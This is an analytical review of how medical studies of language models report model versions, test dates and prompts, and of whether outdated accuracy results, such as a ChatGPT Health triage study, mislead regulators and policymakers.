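Two of the audits that measured the age of tested models describe the existing guidelines differently. Gringras and Salahshoor list seven details that determine what a study tested: the model release, test date, reasoning mode, access to tools, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work), prompting strategy and sampling settings. They write that these are "still out-of-scope for TRIPOD-LLM" and for the other guidelines. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART already require researchers to identify the model, and that journals only need to enforce this.

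The text of TRIPOD-LLM mostly supports Bin Tareaf and colleagues. It includes four of the seven details: version (item 6a), test date (7c), prompting (6c, 9a and 9b) and sampling settings (6c). Gringras and Salahshoor are right that it doesn't mention reasoning mode, tools or scaffolding.

Gringras and Salahshoor also describe TRIPOD-LLM as a guideline for prediction models, which was true of the original TRIPOD. But Gallifant and colleagues explicitly broadened the scope, and one of the four study designs it covers is testing an existing model's accuracy or suitability for a healthcare task. Most of the medical papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited do this. Their criticism is stronger for the papers on law, coding and education in their sample, because TRIPOD-LLM covers only biomedicine and healthcare.

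Bin Tareaf and colleagues are right that the two main guidelines require studies to report the model's version, but too optimistic in calling enforcement sufficient. An author who writes "GPT-4o" has arguably given a version, and an editor could accept it, but readers wouldn't know which of the three releases answered the questions. Enforcement would work much better if journals required the exact release or, if a chat website doesn't show it, the date of access.

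### What studies disclose

Four audits have measured how often researchers report such details. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from journals in the top tenth of their specialty. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers radiology papers from journals of any rank. The other two are by Bin Tareaf and colleagues and by Gringras and Salahshoor.

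| | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Gringras and Salahshoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 159 in leading journals | 246 in radiology | PubMed records that name a model | 2,381 in medicine |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2024 | November 2022 to December 2024 | January 2023 to June 2026 | January 2022 to April 2026 |
| Text checked | Full text and supplements | Full text and supplements | Title and abstract | Full text |
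| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% (exact version) | 67.8% (or equivalent) | – |
| Test date | 50.9% | 35.8% | – | 28% |
| Exact or full prompt | 49.1% | 41.1% | – | – |
| Handling of randomness | 15.1% | 22.8% (number of attempts) | – | – |

Ko and colleagues assessed papers against the original MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, which they split into 14 components. The median paper satisfied six of them, and the best two papers satisfied 11. Researchers usually named the model but rarely described how they tested it. Only 34.0% of papers stated whether each question was asked in a separate chat, and 13.2% stated whether any test data had also been used to train the model or develop the prompt. Only ten papers (6.3%) stated whether the model had access to the web or other retrieved information.

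The share of papers that reported exact prompts may be lower than 49.1%, because Ko and colleagues, in their detailed results, describe these papers as giving details on at least one element of the prompt's wording or syntax. Suh and colleagues found full prompts in 41.1% of papers, partial prompts in 32.9%, and none in 26.0%.

Reporting of newer settings is even less complete. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at the full text of 524 papers, from all fields, that tested a model with a reasoning mode. Only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Of papers whose model could use tools, 5.6% stated whether it had access to any. By contrast, 71.9% described their prompting strategy. This is easier than printing the prompt, because a statement such as "we gave no worked examples" is enough. Only 1.28% of the medical papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

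### Why the rates differ

The share of papers found to report the model version ranges from 28% to 97%, mainly because the audits used different criteria. For example, a paper might mention only "ChatGPT" in its abstract but state in its methods section that the team used GPT-4 on the chat website. Ko and colleagues would probably count this paper as reporting the version. Suh and colleagues would not, because GPT-4 had several releases, and neither would Bin Tareaf and colleagues, because their program did not process the methods section.

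All 18 radiology papers that Ko and colleagues checked reported a model version, but Suh and colleagues found an exact version in only about a quarter of theirs. The two audits share several authors. Leading journals may have better reporting, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The stricter definition used by Suh and colleagues is a more likely cause, and their figure is more useful to anyone trying to repeat a test.

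Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted a record if its title or abstract contained a version, an access date, a sampling setting or something equivalent. A paper could therefore qualify without naming the version, and details that appeared only in the main text didn't count. The 67.8% figure also includes reviews and commentaries, which had rates of about 36% and often have no single test to describe. Among papers that compared models, the rate was 83.4%.

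The rate for randomised trials was only 50.0%, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised evidence can't be traced to a particular version. This conclusion is too strong, because they didn't read the full texts. A trial's abstract has to cover the patients, the treatment and the outcomes, so researchers may leave the version for the methods section. The sample also included only 58 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%.

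There is some independent evidence of a real reporting problem in trials, though. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials of AI systems published after the CONSORT-AI guideline. The median trial reported 90% of what the guideline requires, but the algorithm version was among the items that trials consistently under-reported. A high overall score can hide this omission, because a trial that reports 13 of 14 items scores 93% even if the missing item is the version.

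In leading journals, 50.9% of papers gave a test date, compared with 28% of medical papers generally. Chance can't explain this 23-point gap, because the standard error of the difference is only about 4 percentage points. The choice of journals probably explains part of it. Of the 18 radiology papers in leading journals, 11 (61%) gave a date, compared with 35.8% in the wider radiology sample, although 18 papers are too few for a precise comparison.

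The search method may also matter. Ko and colleagues had two people read each paper and its supplements. Gringras and Salahshoor had a language model read the papers whose full text a program could retrieve, and told it not to accept substitutes such as the submission date or the end of the model's training. It could have missed a date that appeared only in a supplement. The 28% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the main text of medical papers, but it may be too low for everything researchers disclosed.

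Ko and colleagues checked papers published up to June 2024, before either TRIPOD-LLM or MI-CLEAR-LLM was available in any form. These percentages therefore show what researchers chose to report when no guideline for language models existed, not how well they complied with TRIPOD-LLM.

### What better disclosure can and can't do

Full disclosure would make accuracy figures much easier to compare. Takita and colleagues could not analyse prompts, and Dashti and colleagues could not test the effect of question formats, because reporting was inconsistent. If papers gave the model version, date, prompt and settings, reviewers could group similar tests and measure how much each choice contributes to the variation in accuracy.

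Disclosure also lets other teams check a result, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did using the triage prompt and vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had published.

Even when researchers report everything, nobody can repeat a test on a release that its developer has withdrawn. Park and colleagues encourage researchers to share the model itself where feasible, but a team that tested ChatGPT or Claude doesn't have the weights to share.

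Disclosing a task or a grading rule doesn't make it valid. Everyone in the triage dispute could read the four answer options, but they still disagreed about whether forcing a model to answer with one letter is a fair test and whether advice to be seen the same day counts as a missed emergency. A study of a multiple-choice exam could report every applicable TRIPOD-LLM item and still be weak evidence of how a model performs in conversations with patients. Gallifant and colleagues state in the preprint that the checklist isn't a tool for judging a study's quality.

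TRIPOD-LLM has one item, 7b, that comes close to addressing validity. It requires researchers who test a model to explain how relevant their measures are to the task in actual use and, where applicable, how well those measures match human judgments. For the exam, they would have to explain how a score on multiple-choice questions relates to practice, where doctors have no list of options to choose from. Even a weak explanation would satisfy the item.

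### Whether guidelines change what researchers report

Liu and colleagues credit the original CONSORT statement with substantially improving the reporting of randomised trials. Journals had endorsed it widely over more than two decades. The guidelines for AI are much newer, and there is little evidence yet that they have changed practice.

The 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI scored well overall, but only ten reported using the guideline, and only three of the 52 journals involved explicitly endorsed or required it. The high scores may therefore be due more to general habits of trial reporting than to CONSORT-AI, but there is no way to tell without a comparison with earlier trials.

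Suh and colleagues compared radiology papers from before and after the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared on July 25, 2024. The share that gave the exact model version barely changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave a test date went from 37.1% to 34.4%. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, the only one of these changes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

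This doesn't show that TRIPOD-LLM failed, because the "after" group covers only about five months, and journals often take that long to publish a manuscript. Most of these researchers had probably submitted their papers before the preprint appeared, and the final guideline came out only in January 2025. The fall in full prompts is also unlikely to be a reaction to a guideline that calls for more detail about prompts. Partial prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2% over the same period, so researchers may have been using more prompts per study and printing only examples.

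Longer time series give mixed results. In the records that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, the share that gave a model version or equivalent rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. Guidelines may have contributed, but so may the growing number of models, since "ChatGPT" describes a model less adequately when readers know it could mean a dozen things. Gringras and Salahshoor found no trend in the reporting of test dates. The share of papers in all fields that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to only 3.00% in 2026.

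A better test would compare journals that require a checklist at submission with similar journals that don't, before and after the requirement begins. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest adding their three essential items to journals' submission forms, which would allow such a study. They plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but acknowledge that it could only show whether reporting has changed. Showing that guidelines caused a change would need a separate study.

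## Whether dated results mislead policymakers

Researchers often draw general conclusions from tests of old models, but no published study appears to have traced an outdated accuracy figure to a worse policy decision. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that such conclusions can pass from abstracts into clinical, regulatory and policy papers, but they acknowledge that they didn't follow any chain of citations or measure how readers interpret what they read.

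For an outdated result to do harm in this way, five things have to happen:

1. Researchers publish a result for a model that newer ones have overtaken.
2. Their summary presents it as a finding about AI in general.
3. Journalists or reviewers repeat the general claim.
4. Officials rely on it in a document.
5. The officials make a worse decision than they would have made with current evidence.

The newest model tested in a typical medical paper is more than a year old at publication. There is much less evidence on whether these dated results mislead policymakers.

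### Abstracts that generalise to "AI"

A class-level claim is a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general, drawn from tests of particular models. For example, a study might find that GPT-4o misread 80 of 200 heart traces and conclude that language models can't read heart traces. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make such claims (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

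To get this figure, they had a DeepSeek model classify the conclusions of 18,565 abstracts. It labelled about 42% of them as class-level. Two people also classified a sample independently, which gave 231 abstracts with an agreed label. Compared with these labels, the DeepSeek model missed about a quarter of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. Because it missed more than it wrongly added, the true share should be higher than 42%. The simplest correction is

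true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, sensitivity is about 0.755, and specificity, the share of other abstracts that the model correctly did not flag, is about 0.955. The result is 0.375 / 0.71, or about 53%. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate method that corrects each abstract separately, but it gives nearly the same result.

The confidence interval does not account for disagreement between the two people who labeled the papers. When they disagreed, a language model chose the label under the direction of one of them. One person's labels alone would give 50.2%, and the other's would give 58.6%. "About half" is therefore a fair description of the whole literature, but the share in medicine is less certain because only about a third of the papers are medical.

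Class-level claims are becoming more common. The odds that an abstract makes one rose by a factor of 1.23 per year, which is an increase of about 5 percentage points in a year from a starting share of 42%. Human labels show the same trend, with class-level claims in 42.4% of the sampled abstracts from 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026.

A general claim about language models isn't necessarily misleading. A team has good grounds for one if it finds the same weakness in ten leading models, but not if it tests only one cheap model. Gringras and Salahshoor counted both kinds of claim the same way. If researchers now test more models per paper, part of the rise in general claims could be justified.

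They also found that 8.9% of the 8,921 papers they could judge in medicine, law, education and science had four problems at once. The best model tested was at least 12 points behind the best available one on their capability scale, or about one generation; the setup was basic or incompletely described; there was no comparison with people; and the abstract drew conclusions about AI in general. The share rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough. The lower figure is closer to what critics of outdated research have in mind, though a paper can mislead a policymaker without having all four problems.

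### How the press repeated one result

Coverage of the ChatGPT Health study shows how a result can change as it spreads. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the product under-triaged in 52% of its responses to four emergency vignettes. Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reported that it had under-triaged "more than half the cases it was presented with". That can't be right, because ChatGPT Health chose the correct level of care in about 66% of the clear cases. The article describes the 52% correctly further down, but a reader who stops early will get a much worse impression of the product.

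The article also reports that the product suggested staying at home or booking a routine appointment in some emergencies, but all 33 responses behind the 52% advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This was still less urgent than the reference answer, though more urgent than the article reports, which matters to anyone judging how dangerous the advice was.

Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care at Imperial College London, told Pulse Today that "AI-based triage tools", as the study evaluated them, were not yet reliable enough to guide decisions about urgent care. The study tested only one such tool. Another tool, OpenEvidence, missed far fewer emergencies on the same prompts.

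None of these problems came from the age of the model. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and GPs were discussing the article by late March. A test date in the article would have helped readers later in the year, but it wouldn't have corrected the description of the 52%.

### What official documents cite

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In November 2025, it asked a committee of outside advisers about chatbots that provide therapy. The FDA's background paper was *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

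The FDA's discussion of benefits and risks relies mainly on journalism. For positive experiences with generative AI, it cites four articles from the New York Times, the Guardian and MIT Technology Review. For risks, it cites a Fortune article, a Stanford University web article and a PC Mag opinion piece by a journalist who had tried the therapist persona of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Grok appears in the cited title of the PC Mag piece, but the FDA's own text names no model and gives no accuracy figure for any of these risks.

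Later in the paper, the FDA comes close to making a claim about the whole class of models when it states that generative AI and some language models have shown vulnerabilities in areas where human therapy excels, and that the reverse is also true. It cites a psychotherapy journal article and a consumer guide from US News, but doesn't name the models or say when they were tested. The journal article's identifier contains 20230018, which suggests that it was submitted in 2023. If so, any models it discusses were probably at least two years old by the time of the meeting.

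But the statement is vague, and the paper relies little on it. The FDA used it to introduce a question about safeguards, not to justify a rule. The committee's questions concerned a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression, and the advisers had to say what evidence its manufacturer should provide. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, so accuracy studies of ChatGPT and similar products had little direct bearing on it.

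Concern about chatbots can also come from how many people use them. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health. The *Spotlight* opens by noting that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, to explain why the subject matters.

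The medicine chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes much more use of accuracy studies. Stanford HAI is a university institute, not a government body, but it writes the annual report partly for policymakers. The table lists the chapter's main results for language models in clinical work.

| Test | Result | Model named in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | Correct diagnosis in the list 78% of the time, and first in 52% | o1-preview |
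| Five cases on managing patients | Median score 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources | o1-preview and GPT-4 |
| Difficult published cases, with several AI agents working together | 85.5%, compared with about 20% for physicians | o3, in a Microsoft system |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks in a simulated patient record system | 69.7% of tasks completed | None ("the best performing model") |
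| NOHARM, clinical cases with open-ended answers | 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases | None ("leading LLMs") |

The chapter names the model for all three encouraging results but not for the two discouraging ones. Five results are too few to suggest a deliberate pattern. Still, a policymaker can look up o1-preview and find that OpenAI released it in September 2024, but can't check whether the harm rates are out of date without knowing which models produced them.

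NOHARM also limits its result to general-purpose models giving open-ended clinical advice, excluding narrower tools such as software that writes up a doctor's notes. It reports that 76.6% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. These details help a policymaker at least as much as the models' names would.

Stanford HAI concludes from the o1-preview results that current language models have surpassed most existing tests of clinical reasoning. This claim about language models in general is based largely on one model, which was more than a year old when the report came out. If anything, the model's age probably makes the conclusion too cautious for the best current models, because newer models in the same tier usually score higher. The evidence is weaker for cheap or free models, which may not match o1-preview.

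The chapter's highlights say that the physicians who scored about 20% worked without their usual tools, but the main text says only that their conditions were comparable. Someone who reads only the main text could conclude that the Microsoft system is four times as accurate as a practising doctor.

A result can also change between a chapter and the overview of the same document. The chapter cites a review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. The overview summarizes this as nearly half of studies relying on simulated scenarios rather than real patient data, but about 95% of the studies in the review used no real clinical data.

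Neither the FDA paper nor the Stanford chapter shows an official conclusion that depends on a discouraging result from an outdated model. But two American documents are a small sample, and guidance from the World Health Organization or the UK's medicines regulator might use accuracy studies differently. A systematic check would have to include both.

### Whether any decision was worse

There is hardly an FDA decision to examine yet. On August 18, 2026, the agency released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it isn't guidance and doesn't propose policy changes. MedTech Dive reported at the time that the agency's device centre had not proposed any new policies specific to the technology. Outdated accuracy figures therefore can't have distorted such a policy, though they could in principle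 have contributed to a delay.

General studies also have limited influence on the FDA's reviews, because it judges a particular device for a particular use, based on evidence from the manufacturer. Most AI devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Stanford HAI cites an analysis of 1,016 authorisations through 2024, in which only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from randomised trials. A lack of good evidence about the device may be a bigger problem for these decisions than old evidence about chatbots.

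In England, the government plans to add an AI feature for non-urgent health questions to the NHS app by 2028. Pulse Today's article on ChatGPT Health mentions the plan but doesn't report that the study affected it.

Officials who rely on an outdated figure make a worse decision only if a current figure would have led them to choose differently. Suppose a health service will recommend a triage chatbot only if it misses fewer than 10% of emergencies, and an old study puts the rate at 50%. If the current version misses 20%, the service is still right not to recommend it, even though the old figure is badly out of date. If the current version misses 2%, relying on the old figure keeps a useful tool from patients. Majeed's advice not to use AI triage as a substitute for emergency services or a doctor's assessment would be reasonable for a wide range of error rates.

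Researchers could randomly assign officials to read an abstract with or without the model's name and test date, then compare their recommendations. They could also trace every accuracy claim in official documents back to its source and interview the officials about which claims influenced them. The interviews would be important because a citation doesn't show that a source changed anyone's mind.

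### Errors in both directions

Critics of outdated studies usually worry that these studies make AI look worse than it is, and some do. ChatGPT Health missed about half of a set of emergencies, while newer models caught 94% to 100% of the same ones.

But researchers don't seem to reach negative conclusions mainly because they test worse models. Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant link between negative conclusions and older models. In a simpler calculation that ignored differences between journals, papers with negative conclusions had tested models that were better by 0.77 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. That difference is tiny compared with the roughly 12 points between model generations.

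The test has weaknesses. The language model that classified conclusions as positive or negative agreed with the human labels slightly less often than the researchers had required in advance. They also left out the authors' type of institution, which they had planned to include because it might affect access to expensive models. More importantly for policymakers, the test compares how up to date the models were on the estimated day of the experiment. Discouraging and encouraging papers that were equally up to date then can both be out of date when an official reads them two years later.

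Positive results can mislead too. A high exam score suggests that a model knows a lot of medicine, but in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using capable models chose the right level of care no more often than people without them. A newer model's higher exam score wouldn't correct the assumption that this knowledge helps users, and might strengthen it. Stanford HAI notes that strong test performance has not consistently led to benefits in practice and that effects on patients remain an open question.

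Safety failures found in older models can also persist in newer ones, some of which still under-triage serious breathing problems. An official would be wrong to keep quoting the 52%, but also wrong to dismiss all concerns about triage because the January version of ChatGPT Health is gone. An old result needs checking, but its age doesn't show whether it is now too high or too low.

### Whether late evidence is still useful

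Vinay Prasad, a physician who co-wrote a 2025 statement of the FDA's priorities, thinks academic medicine is too slow to study these products at all. Oermann and colleagues tested three general models and two clinical tools between fall 2025 and February 2026 and published their comparison in June. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad (2026) called the comparison "already obsolete" and argued that writing, reviewing and publishing take so long that such results are useless by the time they appear.

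The argument that dated results mislead policymakers is strong for rankings. A hospital that chose a product in June because it ranked first in February could easily have chosen the wrong one. If results are out of date after four months, most of the medical literature on language models is of no use for choosing between current products.

The objection that results are dated is weaker for other findings. The comparison also showed that two systems can score almost the same on exam questions but very differently on a test of health conversations. That finding is about the tests as well as the products, so it remains useful to anyone choosing how to evaluate the next model.

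Prasad also argues that accuracy is the last thing that will determine which medical AI people use, and that speed and access to patients' records matter more. Some evidence supports this. OpenEvidence reported that 40% of US physicians had adopted it, according to Stanford HAI, although it did worse than the general models in the comparison by Oermann and colleagues. But if doctors choose tools for convenience, somebody else has to check whether the advice is safe, which makes independent testing more important for regulators even if it has little influence on sales.

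Those who favour caution want independent evidence before companies offer a product to millions of people. Ramaswamy and colleagues called for AI triage systems to be validated before their large-scale release to consumers. Nick Mann, a GP commenting on the Pulse Today article, found it astonishing that nobody systematically and independently evaluates such products before they reach patients. On this view, a late study is much better than none, because the alternative is relying on the developer's own reports.

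OpenAI responded to the triage study partly by pointing out that it continuously updates the model. That is a good reason to repeat the test, but not to ignore the result. Every independent study of a frequently updated product will describe an earlier version, so if that were enough to dismiss a study, no outside evidence could count against the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their test cases, so OpenAI could answer the criticism by running them on the current version and publishing the responses.

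The two views are easier to reconcile when the type of decision is clear. Someone choosing between products needs recent results and should give little weight to a ranking from last year. A regulator deciding what a company must prove can use an older failure as a reason to ask for a specific test, but shouldn't treat the old error rate as an estimate of the current one.

### Remedies for policy readers

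The easiest remedy is to include the model and the test date in the claim itself. "AI misses half of emergencies" could become "In January 2026, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to four emergency vignettes." An official who reads the longer sentence knows what to look up and is less likely to apply the result to every chatbot. Gringras and Salahshoor also want peer reviewers to check whether the conclusion is broader than the tested setup supports.

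The free tool FRONTIERLAG takes a paper's identifier and shows how far the tested model was from the best available one. This could help an official who has to read fifty papers in a week. But the tool uses a general capability scale, so it can't show whether a newer model would do better on the medical task in question. Similarly, a date lets readers know that a result may have changed, but they need a new test to find out whether it has.

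A public body could provide that information by running a fixed set of cases on each major release, using the same prompts and grading rules. Other teams showed that this is practical when they reused the ChatGPT Health cases within months. The main difficulties are the cost of having physicians grade free-text answers and the risk that developers will train later models on published cases. Keeping some cases private would reduce that risk but make the results harder for outsiders to check.

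Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access to the best models. Otherwise, they warn, a few well-funded labs with close ties to the industry could do most of the relevant testing, while independent academics test only free models.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes a form of repeated assessment that the FDA is considering, a "competency-based approach" modelled on how doctors are evaluated. Doctors face exams, supervision and public reporting, according to MedTech Dive, and the FDA is looking at benchmarks as part of its review before a device goes on sale. If the FDA relied mainly on benchmarks, it could repeat the mistake of treating exam scores as evidence of usefulness. Supervision and public reporting after release would be a better check on what happens with real patients.

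These plans wouldn't cover most chatbots. The FDA regulates software intended by its maker to diagnose or treat disease, and it notes that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products it has not reviewed. For general chatbots that people also use for medical questions, policymakers would still depend on voluntary testing or new laws.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose randomised trial designs that let researchers replace the model during the trial. The FDA already allows something similar for devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes updates in advance so it doesn't need a new application for each one. The FDA would look at how specifically the plan describes the changes, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the company will monitor performance and inform users. About 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan, according to Stanford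 HAI.

A trial protocol could similarly state which kinds of new model qualify, which safety tests a new model must pass first, and when the switch takes place. The researchers would keep assigning people at random to the model or to usual care throughout, and would compare each version only with control patients from the same period. Otherwise, a change in the patients or the season could look like an effect of the new model.

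The drawback of updating the model during a trial is that each version is tested on fewer participants. If a trial switches models halfway through and the standard error of its overall effect is s, the standard error is about 1.4s for each version's effect and 2s for the difference between them. To detect a difference between versions as large as the overall effect, the trial would need about four times as many participants. A trial of ordinary size could show whether offering patients a regularly updated model helps them on average, but often couldn't show whether the latest update made the model better or worse.
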